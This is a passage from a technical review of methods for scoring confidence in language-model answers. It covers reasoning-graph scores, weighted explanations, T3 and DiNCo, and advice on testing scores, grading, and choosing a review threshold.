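PathConv counts 116 paths to £6 and 25 to £8, if no path may visit the same step twice. There are so many because a path can cross from one response to another wherever they share a step. R1 and R2 would contribute 16 paths to £6 without R5, but they contribute 100 with it, because its two steps provide more places to cross. A response can therefore increase the support for an answer other than its own, even when one is right and the other wrong.

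Listing every path takes too long in a large graph, so PathConv can use random walks. Each walk starts at the question, follows a random link at each node, and adds to the score of the answer it reaches, with a discount for longer walks. These scores don't estimate the number of paths. In the pens graph, ignoring the discount, 80% of walks would end at £6, the same share that plain agreement gives.

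PathWeight is sensitive to how finely a response divides its reasoning, because each extra step multiplies the score. If R3 and R4 had each split the same arithmetic into six steps instead of three, their route would score 2⁶ = 64 instead of 8, and the confidence in £6 would rise from 0.74 to 0.90. The instruction to use the smallest possible steps may make responses more uniform, but it can't guarantee it.

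### Results for the merged graphs

Zhang and colleagues tested these scores with Gemma 2 9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions came from MATH500 (competition maths), the science and technology subjects in MMLU-Pro, and FOLIO (logic problems). The table gives the AUROC.

| Model and dataset | Plain agreement | CenConf | PathConv | PathWeight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MATH500 | 0.753 | 0.767 | 0.809 | 0.815 |
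| Gemma, MMLU-Pro | 0.698 | 0.779 | 0.785 | 0.808 |
| Gemma, FOLIO | 0.761 | 0.783 | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
| Llama, MMLU-Pro | 0.731 | 0.810 | 0.835 | 0.820 |
| Llama, FOLIO | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.840 | 0.855 |

PathWeight beat plain agreement by 0.05 to 0.11. The paper highlights a larger improvement for Gemma on MATH500, from 0.609 to 0.815, but 0.609 is the score for P(True), the weakest method in the comparison. PathWeight also had a lower calibration error than agreement in all six cases. The Brier scores were less consistent. For Llama on MATH500, agreement scored 0.151, slightly better than PathWeight (0.153) and CenConf (0.161) but worse than PathConv (0.103).

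A graph might help partly because agreement among ten responses can take only a few values. Many questions will have six responses out of ten for the leading answer, and agreement can't rank those questions against each other. A graph score can, because it also depends on how many steps those six responses share. Breaking ties at random wouldn't raise the AUROC on average, so the shared steps seem to contain information about correctness. A useful control would add the same number of links between random steps and measure how much of the improvement remains.

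The choice of graph centrality measure matters a lot. For Llama on MATH500, Katz centrality had an AUROC of 0.830, while three other centrality measures scored between 0.643 and 0.692, well below plain agreement. The published results use the measure that did best, and the researchers compared the measures on one of the datasets they report, so the results for CenConf may be slightly optimistic.

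Merging explanations may also make better use of a small sample. With five chains, PathWeight had an AUROC of 0.817 for Llama on MATH500, higher than agreement's AUROC with ten. PathWeight's AUROC was 0.791 with three chains, 0.840 with ten and 0.845 with twenty.

Errors in the links are the main technical risk. Zhang and colleagues found loops in fewer than 5% of graphs and removed links to break them. Most of the loops arose because the checker had linked steps that weren't equivalent. A false link that doesn't create a loop is harder to notice. For example, if the checker linked R5's "£8" to a step in R3, the graph would contain new routes to both answers.

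They also used PathWeight to decide which answers a model should reconsider. Llama answered 49.8% of the MATH500 questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 54.3% when it reviewed the 15% of answers with the lowest confidence, but only to 53.0% when it reviewed every answer, presumably because it changed some correct answers. Sending the same 15% to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave 54.6%, compared with 58.1% for sending every answer. The paper doesn't report the accuracy when answers are chosen by plain agreement, so these results support selective review in general more than they support the graph.

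Dividing by the total for all the answers seriously limits the method, because if every response gives the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 1, whatever the graph looks like. Five responses that all said £8 would get 1, and so would five that reached £6 by unrelated arguments. Zhang and colleagues suggest skipping the graph in such cases to save time. They also chose datasets on which the two models were often wrong, so unanimous answers were probably less common than they would be with a stronger model. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, most sets of five answers were unanimous, so merging the explanations would have added nothing in most cases.

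CoTA and Topo-UQ compare explanations, so they can still give two questions different scores when the answers to each question all agree. Counting answers cannot tell such questions apart, so they would be the most informative ones for testing an explanation-based score. Neither Tanneru and colleagues nor Da and colleagues report results for them separately.

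## Using explanations to weigh the possible answers

Scores that compare explanations with each other can penalize a valid alternative, as CoTA did with R3. Another approach is to assess which answer each explanation supports. The differences between R1 and R3 then don't matter, because both lead to £6.

### Weighting explanations by how well they fit the question

Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, developed a method of this kind for multiple-choice questions:

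1. Ask the model for an explanation followed by an answer, and discard the answer. Repeat this to get several explanations. The paper uses five, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Show the model the question with one explanation and ask whether the explanation is correct, given the question. The probability of "true" becomes that explanation's weight, w.
3. Show the model the question and the explanation again, ask for an answer, and record the probability of each option.
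4. Average each option's probability over the explanations, using the weights.

The confidence in answer a to question q, with explanations e₁ to e_N, is

C(a) = Σₙ wₙ p(a | eₙ, q) / Σₙ wₙ

This estimates the sum over explanations described earlier, but gives less weight to explanations that fit the question badly. Suppose the pens question offers £6 and £8 as options, and the model produces the following values, which are made up for this example.

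| Explanation | Weight | Probability of £6 |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.9 | 0.98 |
| R2 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| R3 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| R4 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| R5 | 0.3 | 0.10 |

The weighted probabilities add up to 3.305 and the weights to 3.7, so £6 gets a confidence of 0.89. A plain average would give 0.79. The increase comes almost entirely from R5's low weight.

Becker and Soatto added the weights because a bad explanation, such as one that only says the answer is always (a), can still lead to a confident answer. To test whether the weights are informative, they had GPT-3.5 justify both right and wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The probability of the text barely differed between the two kinds of justification, but the true-or-false check distinguished some of the justifications for wrong answers. The wording of the check mattered, since the replies did not separate good explanations from bad ones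 when they asked whether an explanation was the most likely one or whether it completely described the question.

R5 would be a difficult case for this check because its reasoning is true but incomplete. Twelve pens make four groups of three and cost £8 before the discount. If the model therefore gave R5 a weight of 0.9, the confidence in £6 would fall to 0.78, slightly below the plain average.

Dividing by the total weight also hides when all the explanations have low weights, which could be a warning. If all five explanations left out the discount and each had a weight of 0.3, £8 would get the same confidence as if each had a weight of 0.9. A user could keep the average weight as a separate score to distinguish questions with only poor explanations from those with only good ones.

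### How well the weighted average worked

The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both long out of date, so the results are mostly of historical interest. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, TruthfulQA, MedQA (medical exams), and the law and physics parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The table gives the AUROC for GPT-4-turbo. The last column gives results for a version of the method that prompts the model to think step by step.

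| Dataset | Answer's token probability | Agreement | Weighted explanations | Weighted, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.755 | 0.734 | 0.875 | 0.849 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.800 | 0.794 | 0.948 | 0.907 |
| MedQA | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.818 | 0.908 |
| MMLU law | 0.757 | 0.768 | 0.782 | 0.713 |
| MMLU physics | 0.859 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.797 | 0.801 | 0.859 | 0.852 |

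The average improved from 0.801 for agreement, the best existing method, to 0.859. The improvement is consistent across datasets, as the paper claims, only if you pick the better of the two versions for each dataset. The main version did slightly worse than agreement on MedQA and physics, and the step-by-step version did worse on law. Each dataset also had only 100 questions. GPT-4-turbo answered 92% of the physics questions correctly, so the physics result depends on about eight mistakes.

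Using explanations to weigh the answers didn't improve calibration. The average calibration error was about the same as for agreement with GPT-4-turbo (0.139 against 0.137) and higher with GPT-3.5 (0.189 against 0.150). Becker and Soatto argue that calibration error is misleading because relying on it means assuming that future questions will resemble the test questions. That is a fair warning about applying one dataset's calibration to another, but anyone who wants to read a score of 0.89 as a probability still needs the score to be calibrated on their own questions.

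For GPT-3.5, the gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 0.789 to 0.800. The method did worse than existing ones on CommonsenseQA and physics, whose questions average fewer than 180 characters, compared with more than 1,200 for law. Becker and Soatto suggest that extra computation helps less when a question resembles a simple classification task. The GPT-4-turbo results don't fit this explanation well, because CommonsenseQA has the shortest questions and saw one of the largest gains.

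They also tested the two parts of the method separately on GPT-3.5. One version kept the weights but replaced the probabilities with the answer that came with each explanation. The other kept the probabilities and gave every explanation the same weight.

| Version | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.789 |
| Weighted answers | 0.767 |
| Unweighted probabilities | 0.805 |
| Weighted probabilities (full method) | 0.811 |

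Nearly all the benefit comes from the probabilities. The small gain from adding the weights is doubtful, because the full method's figure for law matches the step-by-step version's figure in the main results. Using the main version's figure instead would lower the average to 0.800, below the average without weights.

The order of explanation and answer mattered more. When GPT-3.5 answered before explaining, the average AUROC fell from 0.800 to 0.766, and the score got worse on all five datasets. This fits the earlier point that an explanation written after the answer may only justify it.

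### Where the method needs token probabilities

The method is grey-box in the terms used here, although the paper presents it as an alternative to existing black-box methods. The algorithm uses token probabilities in two places. Line 2 takes the probability of "true" as the weight, and line 3 takes the probability of each option. According to the appendix, the answer probabilities come from the model's logits. Becker and Soatto define black-box methods as those that use only samples from the model, and they class methods that need token probabilities as white-box, so their method isn't black-box by their own definition.

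Line 3 needs only the probabilities of a few option letters, so a service that returns the top five alternatives may be enough. If the service returns only the chosen token's probability, you can score that option but not the others. The published method can't run on a model that returns no token probabilities.

### Replacing the probabilities with votes

The simplest text-only substitute keeps the weights and gives each explanation one vote, for the answer it reached:

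C(a) = (total weight of the explanations that reach a) / (total weight of all explanations)

For the pens, £6 gets (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3.7 = 0.92, compared with 0.89 from the probabilities. They are close because each explanation in the example clearly supports one answer.

The published method and voting give different confidences when an explanation leaves the model unsure of the answer. Suppose the rounding in R3 and R4 left the model unsure, so that the probability of £6 after each was 0.55 instead of 0.95. The published method would give £6 a confidence of 0.72, but voting would still give it 0.92, because a vote counts as much as any other of the same weight even when the explanation barely favours £6.

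Like the merged-graph scores, weighted votes always give a unanimous answer a confidence of 1, even if every weight is low. The published method, however, could give one unanimous answer a confidence of 0.97 and another 0.75.

The weights are also token probabilities, so they need a substitute too. A single reply of "true" or "false" gives a weight of 1 or 0. If the model rejected only R5, £6 would get a confidence of 1. If it accepted all five explanations, £6 would get 0.80, the same as plain agreement. A user could ask for a percentage, or repeat the true-or-false question and count the "true" replies. A separate entailment model could supply the weight, although one trained on ordinary sentences might be poor at checking arithmetic.

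The version with weighted answers in the table above is the nearest published test of this substitute. It did worse than plain agreement, which needs no weights, with an average AUROC of 0.767. Its weights still came from token probabilities, so a version that used only text might do even worse. This evidence gives little reason to prefer weighted votes to counting answers.

A closer substitute is to estimate the probabilities by sampling. The user asks the model for an answer ten times with each explanation and counts how often it chooses each option. Five explanations take 50 requests, plus any needed for the weights. Ten replies would usually be enough to distinguish a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.55, but not from 0.98, because an option with a probability of 0.95 would be chosen all ten times in 60% of cases, and one with 0.98 in 82%.

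Another problem is that a reasoning model shown R5 and asked for an answer may work through the question again in its hidden reasoning and reply £6. That reply would be weak evidence of what R5 implies, so this substitute is better suited to models that allow reasoning to be turned off.

### Arguing for every option

Sampled explanations all come from the model's usual way of answering, so if the model always forgets the discount, every explanation will support £8. *Think Twice Before Trusting* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that models trust their own answers too much and should have to consider answers they wouldn't have given.

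They first tested the idea by pairing each question with a version that people had edited to change the correct answer. If a model gives both questions the same answer, at least one answer must be wrong. For the pens, the edited question could leave out the discount, which would make £8 correct. A model that ignores discounts would answer £8 both times, and the matching answers would reveal the mistake even if the model made it every time. If £6 and £8 are the only options and the model's confidence is 0.9 in both answers, their formula lowers the confidence in the original answer to (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. This adjustment improved the AUROC, but it requires someone to write an edited version of every question.

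Their main method, T3, needs no edited questions:

1. Ask the model to justify each option in turn as the correct answer.
2. Put all the justifications into one prompt, and ask for the model's best guesses with a probability for each.
3. Repeat line 2 with the justifications in reverse order, and average the probabilities.

Suppose the pens question has three options. The model would justify £6 by applying the discount. It might justify £8 by pricing four groups of three at £2 each, and £10 by adding 25% instead of subtracting it. If it then gives £6 a probability of 0.85 in one order and 0.75 in the other, its confidence is the average, 0.80. T3 takes N + 2 requests for N options, so it takes five here. It uses only text, so it is a black-box method.

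The main tests used GPT-3.5 and 300 questions from each of six datasets. The task in IMDB and Flipkart is to judge whether a review is positive or negative, and in SNLI and HANS it is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. CommonsenseQA and PIQA test everyday knowledge. The table gives the AUROC. The agreement scores come from 30 responses with reasoning. The prompt average, a method called CAPE, is the mean of the stated confidences from five differently formatted prompts.

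| Dataset | Agreement | Stated confidence, one prompt | Stated confidence, five prompts | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.756 | 0.828 | 0.877 | 0.879 |
| Flipkart | 0.728 | 0.793 | 0.764 | 0.813 |
| SNLI | 0.667 | 0.636 | 0.690 | 0.779 |
| HANS | 0.594 | 0.533 | 0.719 | 0.699 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.818 | 0.694 | 0.787 | 0.835 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.768 | 0.879 | 0.834 |

T3 beat agreement on all six datasets with far fewer requests. Its calibration error was also below 0.05 on every dataset except SNLI, where it was 0.157. However, its lead over the five-prompt average was small, at 0.807 to 0.786 averaged over the six datasets. The five-prompt method takes about as many requests as T3 and needs no justifications.

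Three variations help show which parts of T3 matter. When Li, Wang and colleagues replaced the justifications with ordinary chains of thought, the average AUROC fell to 0.716. More text alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and the text apparently needs to cover the other options. When they had the model judge each justification in a separate prompt and averaged the results, the AUROC was 0.755. When they used only one order for the justifications, it was 0.738. The position of a justification clearly influences the model's judgment, so the reversed order is worth keeping even though it requires another request.

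The results were weaker elsewhere. On CommonsenseQA with GLM-4, a Chinese model, T3 scored 0.725 and agreement scored 0.831. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, T3 on its own wasn't the best method on any of the three datasets. Gemini often didn't follow the instruction to defend a given option, and instead chose an answer and explained it.

T3 also needs a list of options. For open-ended questions from TruthfulQA, the researchers used one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GLM-4 as the options. T3's AUROC was 0.623, about the same as agreement's 0.629.

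Becker and Soatto tried to reproduce an earlier version of the method with the same release of GPT-3.5. They got an AUROC of 0.688 on CommonsenseQA, well below the published 0.835, and an average of 0.666 across their five datasets. They suggest the most likely reason is the difference in questions. The order of the justifications probably doesn't explain the gap, because it made almost no difference on CommonsenseQA in the original tests. Results vary between samples of 250 to 300 questions, but this gap is large, so T3 needs testing on a user's own questions before they rely on it. Wang and Zhang included T3 in their 2026 benchmark.

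### When a wrong answer gets a persuasive case

A model told to defend £8 will usually produce a defence, even if no sound one exists. It might write, "£2 for three is the price after the discount, so four groups of three cost £8." Nothing in the question supports this reading, but the explanation is fluent and accounts for the discount, so it could lead the model to move some of its confidence from £6 to £8.

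The same mechanism explains T3's successes. In one PIQA example, the model had given a wrong answer a confidence of 0.70. The justification for the other option included a good reason to prefer it, and the confidence in the wrong answer fell to 0.45. Justifications improve the ranking only if those for true options tend to be better than those for false options. That seems likely when the model has the relevant knowledge but didn't use it in its first answer. When it has little relevant knowledge, it may have no way to identify the better justification.

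Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found evidence that models become more confident in a claim just because it appears in the prompt, especially when they know little about the subject. They call this suggestibility. In their example, a model that doesn't know when Kang Ji-hwan was born gives 60% confidence to 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to 1990. To test for the effect, they had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten possible answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, then added up the ratings for each question after adjusting for answers that overlapped. Consistent probabilities for competing answers can't total more than 1, but these totals often did, and they were higher on average for questions the model got wrong.

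In this experiment, the answers had no arguments attached. Adding them would presumably make the effect stronger, although the study didn't test that. T3's joint prompt makes the model weigh the options against each other, so it is unlikely to give 60% to each of two incompatible answers, but it can still favor the answer with the better-written argument.

ArgLLMs, a related method, builds a tree of arguments for and against an answer and has the model rate each one. Suppose the wrong answer, £8, starts with a confidence of 0.6. The only argument for it, the false claim about the price, gets a rating of 0.9, and the only argument against it, that the discount is missing, gets 0.7. The difference of 0.2 closes a fifth of the gap between 0.6 and 1, which raises the confidence to 0.68. In Wang and Zhang's tests on open-ended questions, ArgLLMs had an average AUROC of 0.72, no better than asking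 the model for a single number after step-by-step reasoning. They suggest that the debates sometimes focus on secondary points, and that overconfident ratings of individual arguments carry through to the final score.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin's DiNCo corrects for suggestibility by dividing an answer's rating by the total for all the rival answers. With ten requests, it was better calibrated than measuring agreement across a hundred. DiNCo doesn't use written justifications, but the same division could be applied to T3 by rating each option next to its own justification. The version of T3 with separate prompts came close to this, but it didn't test the correction because it averaged the ratings without dividing by their total.

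### Looking for flaws in one explanation

Another way to counter a persuasive explanation is to ask what is wrong with it. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, call this introspective uncertainty quantification. A model answers a question and states its confidence. A fresh instance of the same model then reads only the question, reasoning and answer from that conversation, and states its own confidence that the answer is correct, without proposing a new one.

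They compared three prompts for the second stage:

- IUQ-Low asks the model to think about the reasoning and rate the answer.
- IUQ-Medium asks it to identify the flaws in the reasoning first.
- IUQ-High is the same as IUQ-Medium but leaves out the original confidence, so that the earlier number can't influence the new one.

This approach suits R5 because a reader who compares "four groups of three; £8" with the question can notice that the discount is missing. Methods that rate or match individual steps have no step to flag. The approach also needs only one explanation, so it could catch a mistake that every sample repeats. But the model is reviewing its own explanation, and whatever led it to leave out the discount may also lead it to miss the omission.

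The experiment covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult. Mei and colleagues prompted models that didn't provide their reasoning to include it in the visible response. In those cases, the reviewer may have read an account written for the user rather than the reasoning that produced the answer. They left out Gemini because it gave too little support for analysing its reasoning.

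On average, the neutral prompt slightly increased calibration error and made the models more overconfident. Asking for flaws reduced the error on most datasets, especially SimpleQA. But the results differed by model. Calibration improved for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but got worse for Claude, whose share of ratings between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude was the best calibrated of the three before the review, so it had the least overconfidence to correct, but that doesn't explain why its confidence rose.

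The results don't establish that the reviewers found real flaws. The prompt tells the model to identify "the flaws", which implies that there are some and could lower its confidence in every answer. All the models answered fewer than 40% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and across the study they typically stated confidences above 85%, so subtracting 30 points from every rating would have greatly improved calibration on those questions without any review of the reasoning. Mei and colleagues measured only calibration, not AUROC, so their results can't distinguish a careful review from a general drop in confidence. Wang and Zhang described the method but didn't test it.

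Some older evidence on ranking comes from Li, Wang and colleagues, who compared T3 with a simpler review in which GPT-3.5 explained and rated one given answer without seeing any earlier reasoning. The simpler review had an AUROC of 0.586 on CommonsenseQA and 0.728 on Flipkart, compared with 0.835 and 0.813 for T3. At least for GPT-3.5, judging an answer against its alternatives worked much better than judging it alone.

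Longer reasoning isn't a substitute for a critical review, because it can make a model more confident in its mistakes. Mei and colleagues looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three levels of reasoning effort (low, medium and high). From low to high effort, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since every answer was wrong, the increase means that the models stated higher confidence.

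## Testing the scores and choosing a method

Published results for these scores vary so much between models and datasets that anyone planning to use one should test it on their own questions. They should decide what the score should predict, label a sample of answers, and keep tuning questions separate from test questions. They should also measure both ranking and calibration, and check that the score does more than track length or difficulty.

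### Correctness or faithfulness

A score can be designed to predict whether an answer is correct or whether its explanation is faithful, and these goals can conflict. R5 may faithfully describe how the model arrived at £8, in which case it should get a high faithfulness score but a low correctness score.

The labels differ too. Correctness can be checked against an answer key, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the model. One such experiment cuts a chain of thought short and asks for the answer, which takes about one extra request per step. Da and colleagues calculated their correlations on groups of 20 questions with ten responses each. If every explanation has six steps, labelling one group takes about 1,200 extra requests.

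Most users want to know which answers to withhold or check, so correctness is the usual target.

### Labelling a sample of answers

The sample should contain the kinds of question the system will face, and the answers should come from the same model version, prompt and settings. The precision of the estimated AUROC depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total. If a score has an AUROC of 0.76 on 500 answers, 25 of them wrong, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.1, which is wider than the gap between most competing methods. With 200 wrong answers out of 1,000, the interval is about ±0.04.

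Marking hundreds of free-text answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use another language model as the grader. Its mistakes make a good score look worse than it is. Let p be the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and q the share marked wrong that really are wrong. If the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

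The table applies this to a grader that mislabels 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones.

| Model's true accuracy | p | q | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The measured AUROC falls more in the bottom row because real errors are rarer there. Out of 1,000 answers, the grader finds about 48 of the 50 real errors but also marks about 48 correct answers as wrong. Half of the apparent errors are therefore correct answers, which no score could be expected to flag. If a person rechecks only the 95 or so answers marked wrong, the measured AUROC returns to about 0.80.

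Grading mistakes that are related to the score are harder to correct, and they can make the score look better than it is. If the answer key gives "1 October 1998", a strict grader may reject "1998", and a strict entailment model may put the two answers in different groups. Semantic entropy would then get credit for detecting an error that didn't exist. A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model hides real errors instead. It marks confident wrong answers as correct, and these are the errors that agreement can't detect.

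Wang and Zhang had GPT-5.1 mark open-ended answers as correct or incorrect, using the question and a reference answer. Their description of the setup doesn't mention a comparison with human marks. GPT-5-mini answered about 95% of their CoQA questions correctly, so grading mistakes could affect its CoQA results the most. Gani and colleagues checked the model that rated how decisive each reasoning step sounded, and its ratings of short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. A correctness grader needs a similar check, but estimates of p and q are more useful than a correlation.

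### Keeping tuning and test questions apart

A threshold or weight fitted to a set of questions will perform better on those questions than on new ones. In *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026) use separate sets of labelled examples to train the score, set the threshold and test the result. A score that needs no training requires only the last two sets. Wang and Zhang reserved 50 questions per dataset for tuning and tested on 500 others.

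Choosing the best of several methods is also a form of tuning. Suppose ten methods are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent standard error of 0.02. On average, the highest measured AUROC will be about 0.03 above that method's true AUROC. The user should therefore measure the chosen method again on new questions.

Related questions should all go in either the tuning set or the test set. If five questions are about one passage, a random split could put three in the tuning set and two in the test set. The test would then partly measure how well the method handles a passage it was tuned on.

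### Ranking and calibration can disagree

SteerConf asks a model for its confidence under prompts that range from cautious to confident. Its results show why one measure isn't enough. In Wang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5-mini answered 96.4% of CoQA questions correctly with this method, and the AUROC was 0.776. But the calibration error was 0.44, so the typical score was probably not much above 0.5. A user who withheld every answer scored below 0.8 would have withheld most of the correct ones. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini reacts too strongly to the most cautious prompt. A user could use a labelled tuning set to rescale the scores, which would improve calibration without changing the ranking.

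A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee a more useful score either. Cheung and colleagues use step-level scores to decide how much of a chain of thought to keep, counting from the start. At the same level of risk, the score with the higher AUROC sometimes kept less of the chain, because AUROC weights every pair of steps equally, while a single false alarm at the second step discards everything after it. Users should also directly measure the outcome they care about, such as the error rate that remains after withholding as many answers as their reviewers can handle.

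### Checking for length and difficulty

Suppose a test set has 100 history questions, which the model answers with 90% accuracy, and 100 chemistry questions, which it answers with 50% accuracy. A score of 0.9 for every history answer and 0.6 for every chemistry answer has an AUROC of 0.74. That matches many published methods, although the score can't separate any two answers in the same subject. It might be enough to decide which subject needs an expert, but it can't help choose which chemistry answers to check. Measuring the AUROC within each subject shows this, because both results are 0.5.

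Length needs a similar check because wrong answers to maths problems tend to be longer. The user can calculate the AUROC of the word count alone and then test the score within groups of responses of similar length. If the score does no better than the word count, it isn't worth making extra requests to the model.

Users should also test an explanation-based score on the questions whose sampled answers all agree, where plain agreement has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

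### How explanation-based scores compare with simpler ones

Wang and Zhang ran 24 black-box methods on four models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used open-ended questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA, and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. For methods that needed repeated sampling, they drew five responses at a temperature of 1. Not every method suits both kinds of question, so they ran 22 on the open-ended datasets and 12 on TruthfulQA.

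The table gives averages for the methods most relevant to explanations and for their main alternatives. UF multiplies how much the sampled answers agree by how firmly the model sticks to an option when that option's text changes to "all other options are wrong".

| Method | AUROC, open | AUROC, multiple choice | Calibration error, open | Calibration error, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step agreement (CoTA) | 0.698 | 0.502 | 0.283 | 0.165 |
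| Merged graph (PathWeight) | 0.760 | 0.629 | 0.188 | 0.217 |
| Case for every option (T3) | – | 0.858 | – | 0.134 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.692 | 0.156 | 0.166 |
| VPD, one response | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.141 | 0.089 |
| VPD, five responses | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.086 | 0.060 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | – | 0.127 | – |
| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.765 | 0.162 | 0.099 |
| UF | – | 0.856 | – | 0.120 |

On open-ended questions, comparing explanations gave no advantage over comparing answers. CoTA did worse than semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and PathWeight did better than semantic entropy in about half. VPD, in which the model divides its confidence between candidate answers, beat both explanation-based methods on average with a single request.

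CoTA was no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, and for Qwen3-30B and GPT-5-mini it was slightly worse. Wang and Zhang think its test for matching steps is too strict, since sound explanations can differ as much as R1 and R3 do. They credit PathWeight with reducing this problem by merging related steps, but PathWeight is still sensitive to wording.

T3 had the highest average AUROC on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Zhang attribute this to its use of the known options, since it has the model justify each one before comparing them. But the justifications may add little. VPD compares the options without asking the model to justify each one, and with five responses it came within 0.014 of T3's AUROC and had less than half the calibration error.

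T3 also changed the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right option 66.0% of the time with T3, compared with 78.0% in an ordinary low-temperature response. Wang and Zhang suggest that seeing a case for every option may have distracted the model. With five VPD responses, the same model was right 81.4% of the time, and the AUROC was slightly higher than T3's. A user could keep the ordinary answer and take only its probability from T3, but the benchmark didn't test that combination.

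No method was best across all datasets and models. By AUROC, VPD with five responses did best on TriviaQA, SteerConf on HotpotQA and DiNCo on CoQA. SteerConf was strongest for the two Qwen models, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5-mini. Wang and Zhang also report that SteerConf gave slightly more accurate answers to the open-ended questions, and they list its average accuracy as 71.6%. But the 12 accuracies in their table average 69.0%, slightly below the averages for most of the other methods.

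### Limits of the benchmark

All four datasets in the benchmark contain short-answer questions. Explanation-based scores have done best on maths and logic problems, where Zhang and colleagues found that PathWeight beat plain agreement by 0.05 to 0.11. The benchmark therefore tested these scores on tasks where the written steps probably matter less.

Wang and Zhang also changed how the methods got their steps. Zhang and colleagues had prompted the models for the smallest possible steps and sampled ten chains. The later study sampled five ordinary responses and used a separate tool to extract the steps, because the original text was often too long to compare directly. Extraction errors would count against CoTA and PathWeight but not against semantic entropy. Using fewer samples probably matters too, since methods that compare answers generally had a higher AUROC when Wang and Zhang took more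 samples.

They describe Topo-UQ, Da and colleagues' method of comparing reasoning graphs, but didn't run it. Da and colleagues tested it only against faithfulness, so it is still unknown how well it predicts wrong answers or whether it improves on semantic entropy.

Another limitation is that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models. These are likely to answer more of the questions correctly, which would leave fewer errors for testing an uncertainty score.

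### Counting the requests

Topo-UQ takes many more requests than the other methods. To build one graph, the model lists sub-questions, answers each one separately and then connects them. With four sub-questions, each graph takes 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 requests, so ten graphs take 60.

| Method | Requests per question |
|---|---|
| One stated confidence, or one VPD response | 1 |
| Agreement or semantic entropy, five samples | 5 |
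| VPD, five samples | 5 |
| SteerConf, five prompts | 5 |
| DiNCo, as simplified in the benchmark | about 6 |
| CoTA, one original and five repeats | 6 |
| T3, four options | 6 |
| PathWeight, ten chains | 10, plus step matching |
| Topo-UQ, ten graphs with four sub-questions | 60 |

Wang and Zhang label the cost of both semantic entropy and Topo-UQ as "medium", so their labels are too coarse for budgeting.

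Step matching can also require a lot of compute. With ten chains of six steps, checking each step against each of the nine other chains takes 540 comparisons. A small model can make them, but running it still takes compute. Resampling every step takes even more. Gani and colleagues sampled ten continuations for each of up to 20 steps, or as many as 200 for a single chain of thought.

A method's price depends on the length of its responses as well as the number of requests. At an assumed price of $40 per million output tokens, simple sampling with five responses of 5,000 tokens each costs $1. Of Topo-UQ's 60 requests, 40 are for short sub-answers. If those take 200 tokens each and the other 20 take 2,000 each, the total is 48,000 tokens, or $1.92. That is about twice the price of simple sampling, for 12 times as many requests. If the model reasons at length before every sub-answer, the price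 difference could be much larger.

Waiting time matters in a live system. Five samples can run at the same time, but Topo-UQ's three stages have to run one after another.

### Setting a threshold

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and withholding the 250 answers with the lowest confidence removes 130 of the errors. The other 750 answers contain 70 errors, so the error rate falls from 20% to 9.3%. Withholding 250 answers at random would leave it at about 20%. But reviewers then have to look at 120 correct answers among those withheld for low confidence.

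The best threshold depends on the relative cost of errors and reviews. The table assumes that an error costs £10 if it reaches a user, that a review costs £3, and that reviewers correct every error they see. All the figures are invented.

| Answers withheld | Errors among them | Error rate of the rest | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20.0% | £2,000 |
| 100 | 70 | 14.4% | £1,600 |
| 250 | 130 | 9.3% | £1,450 |
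| 400 | 165 | 5.8% | £1,550 |

A review is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 30%. Withholding 250 answers instead of 100 adds 150 reviews, which catch 60 more errors (40%), so it saves money. The next 150 reviews catch only 35 (23%) and cost more than they save.

The 9.3% error rate is an estimate based on 70 errors in 750 answers, with a 95% interval of 7.5% to 11.6%. If the user picked the threshold on the same answers, the true rate is likely to be towards the high end of that interval. A separate test set gives a less biased estimate.

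Some scores don't allow this much choice. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, all five sampled answers agreed in 81% of cases, so a user who relies on agreement can withhold at most 19% of the answers without withholding all of them. VPD and PathWeight take more values, although PathWeight also gives every unanimous answer a confidence of 1.

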